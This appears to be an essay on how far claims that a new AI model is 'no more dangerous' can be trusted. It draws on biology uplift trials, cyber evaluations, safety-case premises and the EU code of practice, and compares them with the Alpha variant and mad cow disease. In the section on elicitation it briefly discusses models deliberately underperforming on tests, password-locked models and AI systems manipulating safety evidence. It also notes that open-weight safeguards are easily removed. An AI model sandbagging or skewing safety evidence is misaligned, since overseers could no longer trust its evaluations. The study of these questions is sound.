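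The trial lost most of its statistical power because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the observed rate, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site notes that with so few people finishing, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Active Site considers a large effect unlikely but thinks a bigger sample is needed to find the effect's true size.

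Other measurements suggested that AI helped somewhat. People with AI learned to grow cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second week and the eighth.

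Even a precise null result would have applied only to a narrow set of conditions. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and did not ask participants to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Participants were novices, so the trial does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a team. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available part-way through. METR counted four new frontier models launched while the trial ran.

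METR reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and that several people revised their estimates of current risk down somewhat. They had inferred from quiz scores that the models would help novices a good deal in the laboratory, but a more realistic test of much the same models suggested they would help less.

### Whether newer models would help more

In the month that Hong and colleagues reported their null result, Zhang (2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87) on biology problems done entirely at a computer. The study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with the models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

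The studies are compatible because answering a question and growing living cells are different skills. Many people took the gap between their results as proof that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, matters. If that were the whole explanation, the laboratory result might hold for later models too, since improved written advice would not replace practice.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans's *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* identified another cause, using the trial's laboratory notebooks and records of conversations with the models. The reanalysis looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them. This step can be done at a desk and should suit a language model. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having ordered the right pieces, but many of them had ordered both right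 and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had combined the right pieces with a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was, because 12 successes out of 56 is 21%, but 12 out of 29 is 41%. If everyone in the AI group who ordered materials had received and followed correct advice, and had then done equally well in the laboratory, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

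Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Because of these improvements, they expect that a new trial might find more uplift, but they did not run one. The finding about mid-2025 models still stands, though their work makes it a poorer guide to the models people use now.

### Cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High in the company's rules. On 1 September, it said Astra was its first model to reach that level. This is the closest of the AI cases to a correction, because the verdict became more serious within 25 days while the model's name and the broad subject stayed the same.

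The Astra case still differs from Alpha in December 2020, because "cannot rule out" expresses doubt, and nobody should have read it as a statement that Astra was safe. The case is more like the three weeks in early 2021 when the British government's advisers went from saying there was "a realistic possibility" that Alpha was deadlier to saying it was "likely". Both bodies warned of a danger before they were confident of it, and later became more confident.

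One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts, and a newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten. The newer checkpoint is a different version, so any real improvement is an advance in the model rather than a revision of the first result. The results are similarly easy to misread as two tests of one model, because both versions have the same name.

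The improvement may also be partly luck. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% with three successes in ten attempts, and about 26% to 88% with six. If the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The earlier result was also not a reassuring finding that could later be revised, since a model that breaks into the network in three out of ten attempts is already a cause for concern.

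### Reassurances that have stood so far

Anthropic does not appear to have revised its September 2026 judgment that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons. That judgment relied partly on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1 in biology and on an exercise with expert teams.

If Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5.1, then by finding Opus 5.5 much the same, it would have underestimated the newer model too. The exercise is more direct evidence than this comparison, but it leaves open Mowshowitz's question of what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

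If Anthropic decides next year that a new model has crossed the threshold, its judgment of Opus 5.5 could still be correct. To overturn that judgment, someone would have to retest Opus 5.5 with better methods and find that it could already do what the threshold describes.

In August 2025, OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was below High even after hostile retraining. Outsiders can check this judgment more easily because the model is open-weight, so anyone can keep a copy. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests of several open-weight models. Her team found that they were comparable in ability to the leading models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove.

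That finding removes one reason for reassurance, since refusals will not stop a competent attacker who has the weights. It does not show that any of the models reaches a particular threshold. Guerra stresses that getting information is a small step toward an attack, and that the risk is very hard to test end to end, so researchers rely on what she calls snapshots of separate parts. A judgment about the overall risk can therefore stand for a long time without being tested.

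### Harder tests or cheap screens?

Biology tests for AI models became harder as models passed the old ones. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published on Cotra's blog, described a problem with this sequence: a model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but passing doesn't prove that it is dangerous. So testers move from a quiz to questions that a search engine can't answer, then to troubleshooting faulty laboratory procedures, then to having the model coach a beginner in the laboratory. They take a failure at any stage as reassurance but respond to a pass only with a harder test.

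Righetti worried that models might match experts on every available test by 2025 or 2026, and that officials and executives might still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. If so, repeated findings of no added risk would partly reflect a habit of dismissing each test as too easy once a model had passed it.

A reasonable reply is that the early tests were only meant as simple screens. OpenAI presented its 2024 study as a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing. A doctor who follows a positive screening test with a more accurate one has not changed the standard for diagnosis. Screening saves effort because most healthy people need no second test, and for several years a low quiz score could likewise make further testing of a weak AI model unnecessary.

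The reply is persuasive only if the second test is ready when a model fails the screen, and in biology it wasn't. The models were outscoring virologists by early 2025, but the laboratory trial didn't start until June, and its results appeared in February 2026. The screens weren't all cheap, either. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading set of biology questions and $2.9 million for another. The question sets do save time, because testers can run them on every new model in the days before a release. But the reply doesn't justify drawing a firm conclusion from a screen, as RAND did in 2024 when it stated that attack planning was beyond the models.

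Righetti also proposed a test hard enough to settle the matter. Non-experts would each get $50,000 and about three months to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half without. Righetti was later a senior author on Active Site's trial, which used much of this design but supplied the laboratory and kept the tasks separate. In the 2024 essay, Righetti had wondered whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough to justify drastic action. In the trial, about 5% of the people with AI succeeded, but so did slightly more of those using a search engine without AI. Anyone who had judged the risk by the AI group's success rate alone would have wrongly attributed those successes to AI.

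### Is there a rate of reversal?

There is too little evidence to estimate how often findings of no added risk from AI models are wrong. Researchers would need a list of such findings and a later, better test of each model. Developers publish new findings with almost every release, but they have little commercial reason to retest a model they have replaced.

Researchers kept gathering evidence about Alpha for as long as it infected people. But a company can withdraw an AI model within a year or two, after which outsiders may be unable to test it. If the model had a dangerous ability that no attacker used, the original finding of no added risk will always look correct.

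The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a revision. Counting advances and changes of standard makes reassurances about AI seem to fail constantly, since three leading developers stopped ruling out help for novices in the same year. But results from newer models do not refute findings about older ones. There are almost no corrections of the original findings, but so few people have looked for errors that this does not show the tests are excellent.

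A modest programme of retesting would help show how often these findings are reversed. If researchers used the best current methods to retest ten models that developers had cleared, and overturned none of the findings, the true rate of reversal could still be as high as 26%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take 59 retests without a reversal. It makes sense to start with open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them.

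## How should a claim that a new AI model is no more dangerous be judged?

Few people retest AI models after release, so readers usually have to judge a claim that a new model is no more dangerous by the evidence that comes with it. They should first check what the developer compared the model with. The usual argument, that the model cannot do the harmful thing, has five premises, and a clean test result supports only one.

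### More dangerous than what?

"No more dangerous" can mean no more dangerous than an internet search, the developer's last model or rivals' models. A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

Comparing a model with an internet search, as Active Site's laboratory trial did, shows what the model adds to the abilities people already had. But once anyone can download last year's models, the tools people already have include AI, and comparing a new model with those tools is a much weaker test. Developers can avoid this by fixing a date for the comparison. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

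A new model is easiest to compare with the developer's previous one, because the developer can run both through the same tests. But small increases add up. Suppose 2% of novices complete a dangerous task with an internet search alone, and a developer calls each new model "no more dangerous" if it raises the success rate by less than five percentage points over the previous one. Four such models in a row could raise the rate to nearly 22%.

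| Tool | Success rate | Increase over previous model (points) | Increase over internet search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 2% | | |
| Model 1 | 5% | | 3 |
| Model 2 | 8% | 3 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 11% | 3 | 9 |
| Model 4 | 14% | 3 | 12 |
| Model 5 | 17% | 3 | 15 |
| Model 6 | 20% | 3 | 18 |

Every model passes, yet novices with Model 6 succeed ten times as often as novices with a search engine. If the developer had kept comparing its models with internet search, Model 2 would have failed. Small trials make the problem worse. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect any one of these three-point increases less than a quarter of the time, but would almost certainly detect the full 18-point increase.

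A developer can also compare each release with the last model it fully analysed. Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it released several slightly better models without analysing them, it would still have to compare each new model with the older, analysed ones, and the growing gap should eventually trigger an analysis. However, the policy gives no number for "significantly", which weakens this safeguard.

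Comparing a model with its rivals shows how much its release adds to a danger that would exist without it. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison for gpt-oss, and Anthropic has also given it a larger role. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

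Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The objection is that every developer can make the same argument, and each can truthfully report that it adds little to the existing danger while the total danger keeps rising.

Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this. The company says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If the comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. A reader who sees "no more dangerous than other models" should look for a statement of how dangerous those other models are.

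### The inability argument

An argument that a system is unable to do harmful tasks has to hold even when nobody tries to prevent it from doing them, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). A model's refusals therefore don't count as evidence of inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example in which a developer argues that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. The developer must justify the thresholds and show that the tests measure what they are supposed to.

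A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute, provides a template for making this argument about the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first identifies the ways a model could cause harm, then chooses safer or simpler proxy tasks to stand in for each harm, decides how to run them, and connects the results to the overall claim. Each connection is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

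Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to publish these assumptions and justify them, and outside experts to review the justifications. For a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, the main premises are:

1. The tests stand for the harm.
2. The testers brought out what the model can do.
3. The model did not underperform on purpose.
4. The result is below the threshold by an adequate margin.
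5. Later improvements will not close the gap.

If each premise were 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true. A false premise removes a reason for thinking the model safe, but the model may still be safe, so the remaining 41% is not the chance that it is dangerous. The premises are also unlikely to be independent, since poor elicitation lowers the score, which makes the margin look bigger than it is.

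### Do the tests stand for the harm?

A model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if causing the harm requires the ability to do that task. For example, a model might fail when testers ask it to find new flaws in a company's software, but an attacker might still use it to write emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains that attackers can usually carry out a threat using any of several combinations of abilities. A model that has even one of these combinations poses the threat, so the developer has to show that it has none of them.

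The best evidence is a list of routes to harm, drawn up with specialists, and an explanation of why each tested step is unavoidable. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to provide this for human attackers, though doing so would be difficult if the attackers had a state's resources. They do not see how developers could provide it for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no one had considered.

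The usual mistake is to test one part of a project and judge the whole by it. For instance, a low score on a biology quiz is poor evidence of how dangerous a model is when it works with laboratory software and a trained biologist, because together they may not depend on the knowledge the quiz tests.

### Did the testers see the model's best?

Evidence for the second premise includes a list of the methods testers tried, scores at several computing budgets and a reason to think likely attackers could do no better. Testers often fall short because they leave out easy techniques. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. The company believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

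Differences in elicitation can affect scores more than differences between models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety work, gave an example in 2025. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's testers scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the previous version at 0.21. METR had earlier scored that previous version at 0.51 on the same tasks. As with Astra and Sol, comparing scores from different set-ups would have made the new model look weaker.

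Stein-Perlman also described how Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on its only test of AI research ability. Allowing several attempts raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72. A claim that a new model is no more capable than an old one therefore needs new tests of both models using the same methods.

The third premise is that the model did not hold back. Evidence for this comes from further training and from experiments like those on password-locked models. The most basic mistake is to treat a low score as inability without any such check. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could justify this premise for a model that might act on its own. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems can automate AI research, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated much of the safety evidence.

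Reading the model's attempts helps outsiders check both premises, because they can see whether the model refused, gave up early or had a broken tool. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for AI must send regulators at least five random samples from each relevant test, and regulators can ask for more. If a broken tool spoiled one attempt in five, five random samples would include no spoiled attempts about a third of the time.

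### Is the result far enough below the threshold?

A test score supports a claim that a model can't do something dangerous only if the developer has decided what score would indicate that it can. Irregular recommends grouping tasks by difficulty, running each one several times and plotting how often the model succeeds at each level. Testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls below that rate.

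Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of attempts at level 1, 60% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 4% at level 4. Drawing straight lines between these points gives a capability level of about 3.6 with a cut-off of 10% and 2.25 with a cut-off of 50%. If the danger threshold were level 3, the model would be above it with the first cut-off and below it with the second, so a developer who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could choose which side of the threshold the model fell on.

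The margin also has to allow for chance. If the 4% at level 4 came from one success in 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 20%. So the model's true success rate at level 4 could be above the 10% cut-off, which would put its capability level above 4.

Stein-Perlman mainly criticized company reports for not explaining which results would have changed their conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. OpenAI noted that o3 was approaching the highest score that one of the tests could measure. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat experts. OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but could not yet do so. Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of how the results supported that conclusion.

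He made similar complaints about other developers. Google DeepMind gave the results of six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic repeatedly said that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities, so being weaker than Opus 4 did not show that Sonnet 4 lacked them.

The criticism still applies to the biology part of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz's question about the expert-team exercise shows. Anthropic's threshold describes the kind of specialist a model would have to replace, but does not specify a test score.

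The criticism applies less to Anthropic's claims about AI research. Anthropic has said that a model crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in pace, making two years' progress in one, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. Measuring this would still take judgment, but readers at least know what Anthropic would have to observe.

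Anthropic partly answers the criticism in its policy, saying that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore decided to publish sabotage risk reports for all later frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for proof that they had crossed the threshold.

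That is a good reason not to settle now on tests for models two years away, but a weaker reason for a developer not to say what result would cross the threshold in a test it is about to run. Before an exercise with expert teams begins, the developer can write down that it will treat the threshold as crossed if the model saves them, for example, an average of 20 days. If it later thinks the number was wrong, it can explain why, and readers can judge the explanation.

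### Will the gap last?

A model that is safely below a threshold in October may no longer be by the following June, because people will have found better ways to use it. The evidence for the fifth premise is a forecast of those improvements, a margin large enough to cover them, and a date for retesting.

A developer can use the margin between a model's success rate and the threshold to estimate how long a finding will hold. If a model succeeds at 4% of attempts and the threshold is 10%, its success rate would have to rise 2.5-fold to reach the threshold. If better tools doubled the rate every eight months, that would take about ten and a half months. A developer who expected this would need to repeat the tests well before then.

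Developers have found such forecasts difficult. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one field to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques. It relied on rough predictions and thought the risk was minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly.

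Forecasts about the next generation of models require even more assumptions. Developers often look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown that the precursors must come first, or that the gap will be long enough for testers to notice. A simpler and more common failure is to publish a conclusion without an expiry date.

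Barnett and Thiergart think regulators should stop the development of high-risk systems if tests show unacceptable danger or if developers cannot show that their assumptions are very likely to be true. They also believe developers cannot justify many of these assumptions today, so a strict version of the rule could stop much of the work on advanced models. Whether that is a flaw depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Readers who reject the rule can still use the list of assumptions to find weak points in a developer's claim.

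### What current rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers all five premises. It applies to the most capable models, and signing is voluntary. Developers who sign must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market and run lighter tests at set points throughout its life. They do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

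The code requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, to reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and they must give the model tools like those it will have in expected use. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with this standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results for five attempts in some weapons tests.

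Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their justification would no longer hold. This is close to what Stein-Perlman asked for, although the public may see only a summary. Signatories must set a safety margin too, and consider possible under-elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar past assessments when they do. They have little evidence about that accuracy because hardly anyone retests old models.

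The code has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each kind of risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on short, up-to-date tests of general and risk-specific ability are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
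- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in behaviour or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The developer must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. In return, it does not have to bring in independent testers for that risk. If the model qualifies, the developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report, so the public may see less evidence for a claim that a model is "no more dangerous" than for a claim about an entirely new kind of model.

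This avoids repeating expensive work for a minor update, but it relies heavily on the short tests, which cannot distinguish between two models that both get nearly full marks. The Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house research service, describes safety benchmarks as still in development.

A mistake about the reference model can also carry over to the models compared with it. A model released before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the code's full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer reference model must have completed that assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the assessment work it skipped. These conditions don't tie the developer to one reference, so small increases in risk could add up if it kept choosing newer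 ones.

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly released models every three to six months, rather than with every release. A significantly more capable model triggers a separate analysis between reports.

A claim that a model is "below the threshold" should also specify the version of the company's rules, because those rules change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists an OpenAI framework from April 2025 and a Google one from September 2025. If a developer has rewritten a threshold since its last model, "not reached" may mean different things for the old and new models.

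### Assessing an invented claim

Kaur provides a template listing 22 items for developers to report about each null result. Developers already have most of this information. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one measure for which the developer gave exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

A shorter list of questions from that template is enough to assess most claims. Suppose a system card includes the sentence "We found no evidence that Cedar 4 is more dangerous than Cedar 3 in biology." The rest of the card provides these answers.

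| Question | Answer in the invented card |
|---|---|
| Which harm, and which attackers? | Help for novices in making known biological agents |
| How many trials, and how many harmful results? | 400 prompts for each model, one answer each, none harmful |
| How alike were the trials? | 20 families of 20 similar prompts |
| How large an increase could the test detect? | Not given |
| How often does the method succeed against a model with the ability, and against an acceptable one? | Prompts: not given. Expert attack: 8 of 10 runs against a model with the ability; no figure for an acceptable one |
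| Did testers try reworded requests, other languages and new kinds of attack? | No, English only |
| What result would have changed the conclusion? | Not given |

According to the card, the prompts went to the released versions, which refuse harmful requests. One expert team also spent three weeks with a version of Cedar 4 that does not refuse them, and could not get a complete plan from it. The team did not test Cedar 3.

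Zero harmful answers to 400 prompts puts an upper limit of 0.75% on the harm rate. This limit rises to about 1.4% under a statistical model of the kind Kaur recommends, if answers within each family have a correlation of 0.1. The comparison between the models is much weaker. Kaur calculates that 400 prompts per model give only an 18.7% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Both models also refuse harmful requests, so Cedar 4 could know far more biology than Cedar 3 and still get the same score.

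The expert team's failure is better evidence about ability. If the method would succeed against 80% of dangerous models and, say, 10% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to about 22% of their earlier value (0.2/0.9). But eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 44%. At that rate, the failure would cut the odds only to about 62% of their earlier value.

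Whether this is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur gives a rule for the factor by which the evidence must reduce the odds:

required factor = 1 / (L × starting odds)

Here L is the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. If L is 100 and the odds of danger start out even, the evidence must cut the odds to a hundredth. That would take four failed campaigns by separate teams at the 80% success rate, or ten at the 44% rate, and the developer has one. Someone who thought danger unlikely from the start, or who set L lower, would need fewer.

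The card therefore does not support the comparison with Cedar 3. The strongest claim it supports is about Cedar 4 alone:

> The released version of Cedar 4 gave no harmful answers to 400 English-language requests for help with known biological agents. Its rate of harmful answers to requests like these is probably below about 1.4%, if similar requests are only weakly correlated. One expert team tried for three weeks to get a complete plan from a version that does not refuse, and failed. The team's method had succeeded in eight of ten runs against a model known to be able to produce one. We have not tested other languages or new kinds of attack, or established whether Cedar 4 is more capable than Cedar 3 in biology.

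## What should be said and done while the evidence is thin?

Officials and AI developers should say what they have checked, how large an increase in danger they have not yet ruled out, and when they expect to know more. Whether to take precautions in the meantime depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The British government's handling of mad cow disease shows the harm reassurance can do when it becomes a policy in itself.

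### Mad cow disease

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) in British cattle in November 1986. It belongs to a family of fatal brain diseases, including scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people, that can take decades to produce symptoms. Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, told Parliament that ministers knew by 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a possible link with human health, but did not tell the public (Hansard, 2001).

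The government asked a zoologist, Sir Richard Southwood, to lead a working party on BSE. In February 1989 his group reported that the disease was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. It added that if this assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

The optimism came largely from research on scrapie. By 1987 Brown and colleagues had completed a 15-year study of CJD in France and a review of the world's literature, and had found no sign that people catch scrapie from sheep. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, considers their conclusion justified because they had searched thoroughly and for long enough. Scientists then assumed that BSE would behave the same way, which no amount of data on scrapie could establish.

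In May 1990 vets found a brain disease similar to BSE in a domestic cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so this was some evidence that BSE could infect animals that scrapie could not. The government's advisory committee on these diseases held an emergency meeting and wrote that any risk from beef was "minute" and that there was "no scientific justification for not eating British beef". That same week John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In January 1994 the Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD.

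Nobody had yet found a human case, but that was very weak evidence of safety. If BSE could infect people and took ten years or more to make them ill, there would probably still have been no cases in 1990, so finding none was almost as likely as if BSE could not infect people. Calman partly acknowledged this in October 1995 when he said that monitoring of CJD had to continue for some years because of the long incubation period, but in the same statement he called beef safe to eat.

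On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of CJD in unusually young people, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The disease has since killed about 180 people in Britain.

The official BSE Inquiry (2000), led by Lord Phillips, concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. But the Inquiry judged that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", because the public felt betrayed when the news came. In a passage quoted by Cummings, it said officials had answered each new concern with "the same refrains", that there was no evidence of transmission to humans and that beef was safe. People stopped mentioning Southwood's warning, and for years they cited his report as if it had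 settled the matter.

The reassurance also weakened the government's precautions. In 1989 the government had banned brain, spinal cord and certain other organs from human food, which was the right measure if BSE could infect people. But it did not make clear to the people carrying out and enforcing the ban that BSE might endanger humans, so they had less reason to be strict. Brown told Parliament that the Inquiry had identified significant failures in enforcement.

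### Objections to the phrase

The phrase "no evidence" was accurate for most of the BSE affair, and critics object to it partly because it is so easy to use accurately. Braithwaite (2013), in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, attacks the wording "there is no evidence to suggest", which he found 3,055 times in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. He points out that there is no evidence to suggest that ambulances save more lives than taxis for people with severe internal bleeding, because nobody has run the trial.

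Braithwaite thinks the phrase seems precise but is ambiguous. A doctor who uses it about a treatment may mean that studies have shown no benefit, that the studies are inconclusive, or that benefits and risks are closely balanced. He wants doctors to say which they mean. For inconclusive studies, he offers two wordings, one for a doctor who doesn't know what is best and one for a doctor whose experience or other knowledge favors one option. The second would be useful in an outbreak, when officials often have grounds for a guess before they have data.

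The blogger Scott Alexander similarly complains in *The Phrase “No Evidence” Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) that journalists use "no evidence" both for claims that are plausible but unchecked and for claims that researchers have shown to be false. Readers who are told there is "no evidence" that the coronavirus spreads between people, and then learn that it commonly does, have less reason to believe a later article saying there is "no evidence" that vaccines killed 45,000 people.

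Alexander also argues that what people should believe depends on more than studies. Nobody has collected evidence that Henry VIII had a spleen, but he obviously had one. A day after this essay, the *Financial Times* published a "no evidence" headline about whether a new COVID-19 variant was less lethal. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) reports that after the study behind the headline, users of the forecasting site Metaculus lowered their probability that the variant was less lethal from 72% to 63%. The probability later rose to 80%. The initial fall corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.66, so the forecasters treated the null result as real but fairly weak evidence.

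The ambiguity of "no evidence" can also make things sound worse than they are. In April 2020 WHO said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that this could mean either that scientists had looked for immunity and not found it or that they had not looked yet. WHO could therefore discourage "immunity passports" without saying that immunity was unlikely.

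### How people understand it

Cummings argues that officials use these statements because they know the public will hear "no evidence of harm" as "no harm". Her experiment suggests people are more discriminating when they know how the evidence was gathered. She gave 879 adults eight short accounts of health questions, half real and half invented, and asked whether they accepted the reassuring conclusion. The accounts varied in whether the evidence was complete, for example because enough time had passed for harm to appear, and in whether experts had searched it thoroughly.

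| Evidence complete | Thorough search | Accepted the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 68.4% |
| Yes | No | 33% |
| No | Yes | 16.6% |
| No | No | 10.3% |

In explaining their answers, many participants recognised that a few years without human cases meant little for a disease with a long incubation period. One compared BSE with asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after exposure.

Hindsight may have helped participants, since by then they could have known that BSE had infected people. Existing opinions probably mattered too. Only 17.6% accepted the conclusion that genetically modified food was safe, compared with an average of 33% for accounts with complete evidence and a limited search. But the large difference between the top and bottom rows suggests that the public can judge a reassurance reasonably well if officials explain what they checked. Participants used that information,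 and a headline with only "no evidence" leaves it out.

### In defence of saying something

Officials often have to speak before they have good data. When a new variant appears, people must decide that day whether to visit an elderly relative or go to work. If officials say nothing, people may rely on rumour or assume the government is hiding something. Silence can also mislead people into thinking nobody is worried, as it did about BSE in 1988. "No evidence" is sometimes a fair summary of a long and careful search, as Cummings says of the scrapie research.

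Simply replacing "no evidence" with "not ruled out" does not help either. In 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, although a large body of research has found no link. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports a survey in which Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the new text, the old text or neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar regardless of their politics.

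The defence that officials must sound certain to keep people's trust is weaker. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 British adults read a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then read conflicting information. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated both fell more among those who had read the certain version, and the gap in willingness was about a third of a standard deviation (interval 0.12 to 0.56). *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that the uncertain version did not necessarily reduce trust at the start.

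That was a small online experiment about a vaccine's benefits, so it is only indirect evidence about statements on danger. *Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) found that confident phrases such as "this is proven" corrected health misconceptions better than tentative ones such as "evidence suggests", though both worked. The two results are compatible, because confident wording is useful when the science is settled but reduces trust if later evidence contradicts the claim. First assessments of a new variant or AI model are especially likely to need revising.

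### Better wordings

The first comparison of deaths from Alpha is a practical test because Public Health England could have described it accurately in several ways.

| Wording | What readers learn | How it could mislead |
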